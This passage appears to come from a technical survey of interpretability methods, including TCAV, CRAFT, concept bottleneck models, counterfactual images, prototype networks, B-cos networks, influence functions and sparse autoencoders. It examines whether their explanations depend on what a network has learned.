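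The score of 1 is correct for the random network, since stripes do raise its zebra logit. But the score has nothing to do with zebras, and about half of all random top layers would produce it. A score of 1 at this layer of a trained network is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned to associate stripes with zebras. This argument is weaker in earlier layers, where the gradient varies between images.

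No published experiment seems to have computed TCAV scores for a randomised network. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) comes close by comparing the score for "dog" between two differently trained networks, with random directions as a control. This shows whether the score depends on what a network learned, but not what the score would be for an untrained network.

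Like gradient maps, TCAV has the weakness that adding the same function g to every logit changes the gradients but not the network's answers. With g = −h₁, the gradient in the earlier example becomes (−0.6, −0.1) and the sensitivity falls from 0.16 to −0.44. Every other photograph's sensitivity also falls by 0.6, so the TCAV score could drop from 0.8 to 0. Using the difference between two logits avoids this, as it does for heatmaps.

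### What do the examples define?

A user may label a direction "striped", but the classifier uses anything that separates the two sets of pictures. Suppose most of the striped examples were photographed on grass. Suppose also that the layer's first unit responds to stripes and its second to grass. The classifier might then produce the direction (0.8, 0.6). If the zebra logit depends only on grass, its gradient is (0, 1), and the sensitivity to "stripes" is 0.6. A direction for stripes alone, (1, 0), would have given 0. The user would wrongly conclude that the zebra logit depends on stripes.

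In a similar case from the original paper, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a direction learned from photographs of CEOs, and the top three showed pinstripes. As they noted, such rankings help reveal biases in the example images. This one also shows that the "CEO" direction partly represents clothes.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call this entanglement and found that it made the TCAV results for a melanoma classifier uninterpretable. They also found that the choice of comparison pictures substantially affected what a direction meant. They recommend checking whether related concepts have the expected similarities. A direction can also depend on position, for example by representing stripes on the left of the picture. Nicolson and colleagues use such directions to test whether a network treats a concept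 the same way wherever it appears.

High accuracy does not show that the classifier has found the right concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) trained classifiers without any examples of the target concept, and they still identified it with an average accuracy of 74 per cent across 148 concepts, compared with 81 per cent for ordinary classifiers. Much of the usual accuracy can therefore come from features that merely tend to accompany the concept.

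*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared concept directions from two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal, in a ResNet18 that classifies scenes. Across 32 concepts, the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The similarity was 0.267 for "ceiling" and −0.024 for "rock". The directions were still good at recognising their concepts within their own collections.

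The value of 0.08 is very low, since the similarity of two random directions in a layer of 512 units typically differs from zero by about 0.04. The researchers suspect that differences between the image collections are the cause. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 per cent of the Pascal images and 0.5 per cent of the ADE20k images. However, the comparison covers only directions, and different directions can still produce similar TCAV scores. A simpler method, which predicts the network's answer from the concepts present in an image, did give different explanations for the two collections. The concepts for "hockey arena" included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink with ADE20k, but were "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using example images similar to the network's training data.

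The small number of examples also makes tampering possible. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2023) showed that subtle changes to the concept pictures can reverse a conclusion, making stripes seem unimportant for classifying zebras or corgis seem important for classifying honeycombs. Such tampering requires access to the pictures and a motive. Brown and Kvinge also found that ordinary random noise shifts the scores, which matters to more users because pictures from a search engine vary in quality.

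### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

Some of the instability arises because TCAV counts only whether each sensitivity is positive, not how large it is. Suppose every zebra photograph has the gradient (0.4, −0.29). With the direction (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 0.008 and the score is 1. If new random pictures turn the direction by 1.4 degrees, to about (0.58, 0.815), the sensitivity is −0.004 and the score is 0. *α-TCAV* (2026) attributes the large variance of TCAV scores to this way of counting and proposes a smooth replacement, in which a sensitivity near zero would count as neither clearly positive nor clearly negative. Averaging the scores from several directions could also reduce the variance, but it takes more computation and, according to the paper, makes the scores underconfident.

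*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) also studies the variation caused by the random comparison pictures. Larger sets of these pictures make the direction more stable, but they cannot make the sign consistent when a sensitivity is exactly zero.

Scores can also differ between layers, for a mathematical reason. Nicolson and colleagues call two directions consistent if moving along the first in an early layer has the same effect, for every image, as moving along the second in a later layer. A single ReLU is enough to prevent this. Raising its input from −3 to −2 leaves the output at 0, while raising it from 2 to 3 adds 1, so no fixed step in the later layer matches both.

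*GCAV* (2025) proposes a global concept direction and reports scores that vary less from layer to layer, with roughly the same average. This is convenient for a user who wants one number, but scores that agree across layers can still be wrong. Some of the variation may also be informative. For example, stripes have been found to matter in earlier layers than race does. Nicolson and colleagues recommend looking at several layers instead.

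None of this prevents one concept's effect from being attributed to another. *ICON decomposition* (2026) addresses that problem by auditing concepts jointly. In the grass example, a joint analysis of stripes and grass could assign the effect to grass, but only if someone included grass among the concepts to test. TCAV had the same limitation in the 2022 X-ray experiments, where it revealed the hospital tag only when researchers tested for the tag itself.

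### Letting a program find the concepts

Automatic methods remove the need to think of a concept in advance. Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE) cuts photographs of one class into segments, enlarges each segment to the network's input size and fills the area around it with a uniform colour. It then groups segments with similar activations, removes outliers and scores each group with TCAV. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) points out that the groups have no names, so a person has to look at the segments and decide what they have in common. As with a saliency map, the reader still has to work out which shared property matters.

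Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) object in *CRAFT* that the filled areas can distort the activations and that ACE can assign each segment to only one concept. Their method uses rectangular crops and describes each crop as a mixture of concepts. If the concepts are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), for example, a crop with the activations (2, 1, 3) contains 2 parts of the first and 1 part of the second. CRAFT finds non-negative concepts and amounts that approximately reproduce the activations of all the crops. If a concept looks like a jumble, CRAFT takes the 10 per cent of crops that contain the most of it and repeats the procedure on them in an earlier layer.

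To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1 and observes how much the logit varies. A concept's importance is the share of this variance that would remain if all the other concepts were held fixed:

importance of concept i = E[Var(logit | all other concepts)] / Var(logit)

If the logit is 3 times the first random number plus the second, the variances are in the ratio 9 to 1 and the importances are 0.9 and 0.1. CRAFT also draws a separate heatmap for each concept. In one example, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a "shovel". An ordinary heatmap highlighted a region but did not show why it mattered. CRAFT found two influential concepts, which Fel and colleagues identified as dirt and ski pants, both common in photographs of people shovelling.

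They also ran the method on a ResNet-50 with random weights and report that it passes the test. The three most important concepts for "chain saw" were completely different from those of the trained network and mostly grouped crops by colour. This is useful evidence, but they show only one class and give no measure of similarity. CRAFT still returned three concepts even though the network had learned nothing. Without the trained version for comparison, a user might take a group of green crops for "vegetation".

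Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT and ACE on the three tasks that Colin and colleagues had used for heatmaps. As before, values above 1 mean that the explanations helped people predict the network's answers:

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best heatmap method for the task | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
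| CRAFT, concepts and heatmaps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

On the huskies, people who had studied CRAFT explanations predicted 95.5 per cent of the network's answers in the last round, a clear improvement on the 84.1 per cent for Grad-CAM. On the leaves, the advantage over the best heatmap is too small to mean much, particularly as only 22 to 32 people used each kind of concept explanation in each task and the heatmap scores came from the earlier study.

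The fox result does not fit the "where" and "what" argument well. CRAFT supplies the "what" that heatmaps lack, but people using it still did slightly worse than with no explanation. Perhaps its concepts for the two foxes looked as alike as the highlighted regions in the heatmaps, or perhaps the task included too few examples for any explanation to help.

People don't always see what the crops of a concept have in common, either. In another test, 37 people without technical training had to find the one crop in five that came from a different concept. They succeeded 61 per cent of the time, and 67 per cent with the more specific concepts from earlier layers. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

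### Do the concepts add up to the answer?

Convincing crops don't guarantee a faithful explanation. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) tested the faithfulness of seven automatic methods, including CRAFT but not ACE. For each class, they multiplied the amount of each concept in an image by its stated importance, added up the results and compared the total with the network's logit. They reason that a reader has to do roughly this calculation to get from the explanation to the network's answer.

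For a ResNet-50 that recognises about 100 kinds of object, the difference between the predicted and actual probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.878 for CRAFT and 0.883 for random explanations. The best method, a sparse autoencoder, had a difference of 0.195. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that many visually compelling methods are unfaithful.

The comparison with random explanations makes CRAFT look worse than it is. Its totals pointed to the same class as the network for 90.6 per cent of the images, compared with 1.3 per cent for random explanations. CRAFT's importances are shares of variance, which were not designed to be multiplied by concept amounts, and a mismatch in scale alone can make the probabilities badly wrong. Suppose there are 101 classes, and the actual logits are 10 for one class and 0 for the rest, but the explanation gives 1 and 0. The explanation ranks the classes correctly,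 but its probability for the top class is 0.97 too low.

Scale doesn't explain everything, however. The rank correlation between CRAFT's totals and the logits, which ignores scale, was only 0.068. Predicting the top class is also an easy test, since explanations with perfect concepts but random importances passed it for 97.5 per cent of the images. CRAFT learns the concepts for each class only from images that the network assigns to that class, so it may explain why the network answered "shovel" but not why it ranked "shovel" above "broom".

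Fel and colleagues had tested faithfulness differently, by removing the most important concepts and measuring how the logit changed. Their importance scores identified influential concepts better than TCAV scores did. Kumar and Ahuja object that setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly and can create activations that no real image would produce. Critics of blacking out pixels make the same objection.

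Kumar and Ahuja check their measure by randomising the explanation, not the network. The check shows that worse explanations score lower, but not whether the methods would find plausible concepts in an untrained network.

### Networks that must answer through concepts

In a concept bottleneck model that identifies birds, the first part of the network predicts named concepts, such as "black wing" and "curved beak", and the second part predicts the species from these concepts alone. The second part is often a weighted sum, so a reader can see exactly how much each concept contributed. Changing its weights changes both the answer and the explanation, because they come from the same calculation. A user can also correct a wrong concept and see whether the answer changes.

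The first part is still an ordinary network, and the list doesn't show how it arrived at "black wing". Nicolson and colleagues cite work by Raman and others in which bottleneck models sometimes predicted concepts from parts of the image far from the object. In such cases, the list can include a wing even though the network predicted it from another part of the image.

Information can also leak through the bottleneck, because the concept values are usually not just 0 or 1. Suppose the network gives "striped wing" a value of 0.91 for one species and 0.93 for another. The second part of the network can compute 100 × (value − 0.92), which is −1 for the first species and +1 for the second. A reader would interpret both values as a striped wing, but the network uses the difference of 0.02 to distinguish the species, and that difference could encode something unrelated to the wing, such as the background.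 Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 would prevent this leak, but it would also discard legitimate uncertainty about the concept.

Another problem is that a network may not learn to distinguish two concepts that nearly always appear together in its training data. *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (2023) tried training a separate model for each concept and adjusting the weight of images that contain only one of the two, with promising early results.

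Some concepts may be too hard to learn. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how well the concepts and species in a popular bird dataset could be predicted, on a scale where 100 per cent is perfect. The median was 2.3 per cent for concepts and 65.9 per cent for species. If a network recognises the species so much better than the wings and beaks, it probably doesn't recognise the species by first identifying those parts. But the comparison is uneven, because a network trained for the task predicted the species, while a linear classifier predicted the concepts from the features of a network trained on ImageNet. For scenes, the medians were 7.6 per cent for concepts and 37.5 per cent for classes, and using features from a scene classifier instead made no significant difference.

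### How many concepts can people use?

The bird dataset provides 112 concepts for bottleneck models, and some other methods use more than a thousand. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to mark the concepts present in a photograph, then use explanations for four classes to guess the network's answer. With 8 concepts, people recognised 71.7 per cent of those present and took a median of 17.4 seconds per image. With 32, they recognised 56.8 per cent and took 46.2 seconds.

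The researchers recommend using at most 32 concepts. This limit reflects people's preferences more than their performance. Explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts were chosen by 82 per cent of participants, but participants predicted the network's answer about equally well with all three, with an accuracy between 63.2 and 64.8 per cent. Another group saw only ten example images for each class, without concepts, and reached 60.0 per cent in less time. The concept explanations had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers used only images for which a correct reading of the concepts would lead to the network's answer.

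## Do counterfactuals, prototypes and built-in explanations help?

Counterfactuals, prototypes and built-in explanations help with some of the complaints about heatmaps. A counterfactual image can show a change in colour or texture, whereas a heatmap only marks a place, and some networks with built-in explanations produce scores that add up exactly to their output. But a counterfactual can also contain changes that have little to do with the classifier, and built-in explanations still mostly show which parts of the image the network used, not what it detected there.

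### The smallest change that flips the answer

A counterfactual image is an altered version of a photograph that gets a different answer from the network. If a network labels a face "blond", the counterfactual might be the same face with darker hair. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, describe the usual search in this way:

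find the image x′ closest to x for which the answer changes and which still looks like a real image

Which counterfactual is closest depends on how distance is measured. Suppose the two-pixel classifier 3a − 2b outputs "yes" when its logit is above zero. At (0.5, 1) the logit is −0.5, so the output is "no". Raising a by 0.17 brings the logit to zero. So does lowering b by 0.25, or raising a by 0.115 while lowering b by 0.077. Changing only a is the smallest change if distance is the sum of the changes, while changing both pixels is the smallest in straight-line distance. Pixel b contributed most to the logit of −0.5, yet the first of these counterfactuals doesn't change b. Like a gradient map, a counterfactual shows what would change the output, which may not be what contributed most to it.

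A counterfactual depends on the classifier because the search for an altered image succeeds only when the classifier's prediction changes. Running the network once on the altered image can confirm that change, whereas no single run can refute a heatmap. But a network with random weights also has counterfactuals, and if the search allows only realistic images, they may look as convincing as those for a trained network.

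### How a generator keeps the change realistic

The search must be limited to realistic images because a change too faint to see can flip a classifier's answer. An image changed in this way is called an adversarial example, and a viewer learns nothing from it. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) avoids adversarial examples by using a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps.

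Their program adds noise to the photograph until it is halfway through a 200-step process. It then removes the noise step by step, and at each step it also pushes the picture in this direction:

0.1 × (direction that raises the target class's probability) − 0.15 × (direction that increases the distance from the original)

Both directions have length 1. The first term moves the picture towards the new class, the second keeps it close to the photograph, and the diffusion model keeps it realistic. In one example, the program changed a picture of mashed potato into one of guacamole and kept the bowl.

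A generator can introduce class features of its own. One that has learned what tigers look like will add stripes when prompted for a tiger, whether or not the classifier relies on them. Augustin and colleagues therefore use a diffusion model trained without class labels, so that class features have to come from the classifier.

This works only if the classifier's gradient is clean enough to follow. For ordinary classifiers it is so noisy that the program hardly changes the picture. The researchers' solution is to borrow the gradient of a second classifier, one that resists adversarial examples, and turn it until it is within 30 degrees of the first classifier's gradient. If the two gradients are further apart than that, the resulting direction is:

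0.87 × (gradient direction of the classifier to explain) + 0.5 × (the part of the second gradient at right angles to it)

A small enough step in this direction still raises the first classifier's probability for the target class. But since the first term alone produced hardly any visible change, much of what a viewer sees may come from the second classifier, which would make the explanation less faithful to the first. Augustin and colleagues list the need for a second classifier as a limitation for a different reason, which is that such classifiers are hard to train.

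Twenty people judged images made for a classifier that needed no such help. They found the changes meaningful in 62.0 per cent of the images and judged 34.7 per cent to be realistic. The study measured image quality, not whether people learned what the classifier relies on.

### Realistic flips that still mislead

A small, realistic change can also exploit a quirk of one particular network. To detect this, Bender and colleagues train a second network, with different starting weights, to imitate the original's answers. They then count how many of the counterfactuals also change the second network's answer.

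In one experiment, they added a copyright tag to photographs of faces so that it predicted whether the person was smiling. They also simulated a user who knows the right answers, uses the counterfactuals to correct the training data and retrains the network. The last column shows how much this reduced the network's errors on images in which the tag no longer predicted the smile. All figures are percentages:

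| Method | Images flipped | Flips that also worked on the copy | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0 | 55.9 | 37.8 |
| DiME | 88.5 | 12.4 | 3.0 |
| FastDiME | 57.5 | 14.8 | 8.3 |
| SCE | 94.0 | 100.0 | 69.6 |

(This ACE is a counterfactual method, unrelated to the concept method with the same abbreviation.) All four methods use a diffusion model to keep their images realistic, yet most of the flips from DiME and FastDiME occurred only in the original network. Such a flip still shows how that network behaves, but it misleads readers who take it as a sign of what the network usually relies on.

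SCE is the researchers' own method. It searches for counterfactuals on a smoothed copy of the classifier, so the comparison with the copy favours it. The reduction in errors is better evidence. With a vision transformer instead of the convolutional network, that reduction was smaller, at 30.9 per cent, but still the largest of the four.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up comparison of six methods, shows that the copy test can fail too. It used a classifier for blond hair that had learned to rely partly on the person's sex. SCE's flips passed a test of this kind 96.5 per cent of the time, but many of the images had masks or textures painted over the faces. A meaningless pattern can fool several networks at once, so the researchers now give most weight to the reduction in errors.

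Their new method, DiDAE, uses a large pretrained network to turn the image into a list of numbers. It changes these numbers along one learned direction, as far as real images vary in that direction, and a diffusion model turns the result back into an image. DiDAE reduced errors on hair colour by 35.5 per cent, against 23.4 per cent for SCE, though the SCE figure comes from a single run. SCE did better on synthetic squares, with 90.6 per cent against 77.0. DiDAE's main advantage is speed. On the squares, it made about 48 images per second, while SCE took about 50 seconds to make one.

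DiDAE also searches for shortcuts that nobody suspects. In a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, it found a previously unreported shortcut: a view along railway tracks favours "freight car". However, the counterfactuals often redrew the whole scene instead of just adding rails, and some contained no railway car at all. A reader comparing such a pair of images cannot tell whether the rails, the perspective or the missing car changed the classifier's answer.

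The practical effect of this shortcut also seems small. Among images with tracks, the classifier misclassified 1 of 28 freight cars and 1 of 17 passenger cars. Retraining raised the average accuracy over four groups of images from 96.4 to 97.2 per cent. Correcting the one freight car alone would raise this average by 0.9 points, so the improvement may be due to a single photograph.

DiDAE's calculations had to be checked by drawing the image and running the real classifier on it. In a test with boats, they predicted 309 flips for a direction with the automatic label "hertfordshire", but the check confirmed only 4. For a planted cue, a jet of water, it confirmed 92 of 444 predicted flips. Bender and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their evaluation still lacks a blinded study with people.

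### Do people learn more from counterfactuals?

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues compared counterfactuals with a much simpler aid in a study with 240 people, *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022). They generated pictures of two kinds of abstract animal that differ in the position of their legs, and made the animals' colour and the shape of their blocks correlate with the kind. Then they changed one property at a time to find out which ones the network used. Changing the legs flipped 41.7 per cent of its answers, colour 7.1 per cent, shape 3.9 per cent and background 2.6 per cent.

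The network was invertible, meaning that it could compute an image from its internal activations z as well as z from an image. If w holds the weights of the final classifier, replacing z with z + αw raises the logit by α × (w · w). For example, with w = (1, 2) and α = 0.4, the logit rises by 2. The network then turns the changed activations back into an image, so there is no separate generator that could introduce its own biases.

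Participants judged which properties mattered to the network. One group saw counterfactuals, another saw concepts found by a program, and a third saw only 50 ordinary images sorted by the network's logit. The sorted images worked better than the concepts and about as well as the counterfactuals, although people identified some properties more accurately with counterfactuals. This is a modest result for counterfactuals, which were tested under ideal conditions. The relevant and irrelevant properties also differed little in their effect on the network, since changing the shape flipped hardly more of its answers than changing the background.

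Counterfactuals may be more useful in medicine. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) point out in *GANterfactual* that the relevant information in medical images often lies in texture and structure. A highlighted area of lung doesn't show which texture the network responded to, but an altered X-ray could. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a study of retinal images, eye specialists could hardly tell counterfactuals from real scans. However, such realism also makes it harder to notice a change that came from the generator.

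### Classifying by resemblance

Prototype networks give a different kind of explanation, a comparison with training images. In ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced, the comparison is part of the calculation. Convolutional layers turn the image into a grid in which each cell is a list of numbers. The network also stores prototypes, lists of the same length that each belong to a class, and compares every cell with every prototype:

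similarity = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

Here d measures the distance between the two lists, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, the similarity is 9.2 for a perfect match, 0.7 for d = 1 and 0.1 for d = 9. ProtoPNet keeps the best match for each prototype, multiplies it by a learned weight and adds up the results for each class. At the end of training it replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of the same class. It can then show a user the matching patch and the training patch, for example the head of the bird in the photograph and the head of a bird it was trained on.

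The similarity scores determine the answer, so they cannot be a post-hoc explanation that ignores the upper layers. But the reader still has to work out whether the patches are similar in colour, shape or texture. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) proposes a separate method to explain the prototypes.

Image parts that the network treats as similar may also not look similar to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, trained three ProtoPNets to recognise birds and added imperceptible noise to some of the photographs. A prototype of a bird's head matched the head in the original photograph, but matched the stomach even better once the noise was added. The networks still classified these images correctly, but the explanation no longer made sense.

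Nobody adds such noise by accident, so their second experiment matters more in practice. They saved the training images of half the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves traces that people barely notice. At test time, the similarity scores for these species dropped considerably when the images lacked the traces, and accuracy also fell. The networks had learned to use the compression as a spurious cue, but their explanations showed only matching patches of bird. Like the blurred backgrounds that heatmaps failed to reveal, compression affects the whole image and has no specific location to highlight.

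Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on altered images makes ProtoPNets more robust but less accurate. They worry most about medicine, where a mismatch is harder to spot than a head matched to a stomach. Researchers have already used ProtoPNet and related models on chest X-rays and for Alzheimer's disease, according to the review *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021).

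### Heatmaps from the calculation itself

Other networks are designed so that a heatmap follows directly from how they compute a logit. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, change what each unit does. An ordinary unit with weights w and input x computes ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two. A B-cos unit, as *COMIX* (2025) gives the formula, computes:

‖w‖ ‖x‖ × |cos θ|ᴮ × (sign of cos θ)

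With B = 2, a cosine of 0.9 becomes 0.81 and a cosine of 0.3 becomes 0.09, so a unit gives a high output only if its weights closely align with its input. Training therefore pushes the weights to resemble the patterns that matter for the task. In tests on small photographs, this alignment increased notably as B rose from 1 to 2.5.

For any one image, the layers of a B-cos network together amount to a single list of weights per class. Multiplying these weights by the image gives a score for each pixel, and the scores sum to the logit. Gradient times input also sums exactly to the logit in a ReLU network without biases, but B-cos produces weights that a person can recognise.

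The scores also don't show what the output would be without a pixel, because the effective weights depend on the image. For example, a unit with B = 2, learned weights (0.6, 0.8) and input (0.6, 0.8) outputs 1, to which the two pixels contribute 0.36 and 0.64. Subtracting the second pixel's contribution leaves 0.36, but setting that pixel to 0 gives an output of 0.22.

The Hindered Transformer (HiT), from *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, applies a similar idea to patches. Because the patches in an ordinary vision transformer exchange information, the numbers for a patch of sky may also describe the bird next to it. HiT prevents most of this exchange. Each patch passes its information only to a running total, from which the last layer computes the logits:

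logit = sum of the contributions of all patches in all layers

A patch's contribution still depends partly on the other patches, because the network weights each patch by comparing all of them. Covering one patch therefore changes the contributions of the rest. HiT also merges neighbouring patches in its later layers, which makes the map coarser.

HiT's heatmaps changed in the weight randomisation test. Their absolute rank correlation with the original maps fell below 0.5 after the top layer was randomised, then levelled off. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses, but passing the test cannot show that. The way HiT computes its answer is a better reason to believe its maps. The maps also identified influential patches better than Grad-CAM did in an occlusion test on the same network.

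According to the HiT paper, the maps show where HiT made its decision but not which features it used. Exact maps can also be hard to read, as BagNet's were in the *HIVE* studies.

### Which training images mattered?

Influence functions, the method that ranked training images in the 2022 X-ray experiments, estimate how the network's error on a test image would change if it had trained without a particular example. Finding out exactly would mean retraining the network once for every example. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) gives the usual approximation:

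influence = −(gradient of the test image's loss) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the training example's loss)

Both gradients are with respect to the network's weights, and H contains the second derivatives of the training loss. The estimated effect of removing the example is its influence divided by the number of training examples, with the sign reversed.

For example, a model with a single weight might predict the average of 100 training values. The average is 4, the test value is 3, and the loss is half the squared error, so H is 1. For a training value of 14, the test gradient is 4 − 3 = 1, the training gradient is 4 − 14 = −10, and the influence is 10. Removing this value should therefore lower the test loss by about 10/100 = 0.1. Retraining without it lowers the loss by 0.096, which is close to the estimate.

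Influence is much harder to estimate for deep networks. A ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so H would have more than 600 trillion entries, and programs have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training ended at the bottom of a single smooth valley, which is not generally true of deep networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that the estimates were fairly accurate for small, shallow networks, often wrong for ResNet-50 and very imprecise on ImageNet. Their quality also depended on the choice of test images and on details of training.

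The cause is less certain than the finding. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, considered it unclear and re-examined the procedures used to validate the estimates. One difficulty with these procedures is that two training runs on the same data can produce different networks, and this variation may be larger than the effect of leaving one image out of training.

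Influence functions can help with cues that have no location, such as the blurred backgrounds in the X-ray experiments, but the user still has to look through the top-ranked images and guess what they have in common.

### The case for interpretable models, and its price

Because of the weaknesses of such methods, Rudin concludes that developers should stop explaining black boxes used for high-stakes decisions and instead build models that people can understand. If an explanation matched a black box perfectly, it would be the same model and the black box would be unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs, and the user doesn't know which. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate.

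This argument is most convincing for data in tables, where each column has a meaning and a short list of rules can sometimes replace a network. A pixel has no such meaning on its own, so ProtoPNet, which Rudin co-developed, still relies on ordinary convolutional layers to determine which patches are similar. Hoffmann's experiments exploit that similarity measure.

Chen and colleagues report that ProtoPNet is about as accurate as a comparable ordinary network. For newer designs, the cost depends on how much they restrict the network. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* gives these accuracies, in per cent, for small transformers:

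| Network | ImageNet | Birds | Dogs | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT3 (ordinary) | 81.4 | 83.1 | 90.6 | 93.0 |
| ProtoPFormer (prototypes) | – | 84.9 | 90.0 | 90.9 |
| HiT | 71.4 | 76.1 | 80.3 | 85.2 |
| B-cos | 69.2 | – | – | – |

The prototype network loses little or no accuracy, but it lets its patches exchange information, so a highlighted patch may reflect evidence from elsewhere in the picture. HiT prevents most of that exchange and loses 7 to 10 points of accuracy. In a variant of HiT, merging patches with a convolution instead of a simple average raised ImageNet accuracy from 65.6 to 75.9 per cent, but mixed the patches' information again.

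All these designs also require training a new network. HiT learns slowly and was still improving after 600 passes through ImageNet. Prototype networks are also harder to train than ordinary ones, according to the 2021 review. A developer starting from scratch may accept this, but a hospital that has licensed a finished classifier usually can't retrain it and can only test it or try to explain it from outside.

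## Do explanations of a network's internals pass the same test?

Explanations of a network's internals often fail this test. On the measures researchers usually report, features found inside a random network can score about as well as those found inside a trained one. Some explanations do pass, mostly when they concern something that isn't already evident from the network's input.

Explanations of a network's internals name parts of the network. Some list features, which are patterns in the activations. For example, one feature might become strong when a text mentions economic development. Others describe a circuit, a small set of components and connections that is enough to produce a certain behaviour. Most of this work is on language models.

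Each feature in these explanations comes with a description in words, so the reader doesn't have to guess which property of a highlighted ear mattered. That seems to answer one complaint about heatmaps. The other complaint is that a heatmap may not depend on the trained weights, as Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps don't depend on the upper layers. These explanations start from activations, which the trained weights produce, but this is a weaker safeguard than it seems because a network with random weights has activations too.

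### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a layer represents many more features than it has units. Each feature is a direction in the activations, and only a few features are active at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns the activations x into a long list of feature strengths z, and its decoder adds up the matching directions to rebuild x:

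z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b)

x̂ = W_dec · z + b′

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ zⱼ

Suppose a layer has two units and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations (1.2, 1.6) can be reconstructed exactly as either 2 × (0.6, 0.8) or 1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1). The penalty is lower for the first reconstruction, because its total strength is 2 rather than 2.8. This calculation does not depend on what the network does with the activations afterwards.

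A dictionary typically has 32 or 64 times as many features as the layer has units, far too many for people to describe, so language models write the descriptions. One model reads passages in which a feature is strongly active and describes the feature. A model then uses the description to judge new passages. In "detection" scoring, it picks out the passages that activate the feature, and in "fuzzing", it decides whether the words marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. The score is usually the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true example ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. A description can predict when a feature is active, and so score highly, even if the network never uses the feature.

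### Features in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the 2018 test on heatmaps to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained autoencoders on the activations of each model and of three random versions of it:

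- a version in which noise with the same mean and variance replaced each trained weight matrix
- the same version, but with the trained word embeddings left in place
- the model as it was before training began

They also built a control that should fail, in which the trained model received a new random embedding for each occurrence of a word, so no word had a consistent representation.

For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The random version's reconstruction measures were also closer to the trained model's than to the control's. In the smallest models the random versions scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew. A measure of learning should show a wider gap in larger models, since they presumably learn more.

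Each score averages only 100 features per autoencoder, but a second result supports the conclusion. On the model with 1 billion weights, Heap and colleagues trained some very small autoencoders that reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the others did. The descriptions of their features still scored about as well, so the fuzzing score hardly depends on the quality of the autoencoder either.

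One feature in the random networks is active on the word "trainers", whether it refers to tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Another is active on "Christian", both in "Christian leaders" and in the name of Hans Christian Andersen, and its automatic description mentions "religion or technology". A reader who saw only that description might conclude that the untrained network has a concept of religion.

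Heap and colleagues measured this dependence on single words with entropy, which Hedström and colleagues had applied to the scores in a heatmap. A feature's entropy is 0 if it is active on only one token (roughly, a word) and rises as its activity spreads over more tokens. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random ones, so later features in the trained models were less tied to single words.

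The control also had high entropy, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of learning. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different words and still fitted their descriptions. These features are hard to see in the average score because it combines them with the single-word ones.

### Why random weights keep the words apart

A random network gives the word "trainers" much the same treatment every time. If an activation is a sum of a few directions plus noise, x = Dz + noise, multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives:

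Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The directions change, but the list z of active features does not. In the example with two units, suppose W maps (a, b) to (2a + b, b). The direction (0.6, 0.8) becomes (2, 0.8), and the activations (1.2, 1.6) become (4, 1.6), which is still 2 times the new direction. An autoencoder can find that direction as easily as the original one.

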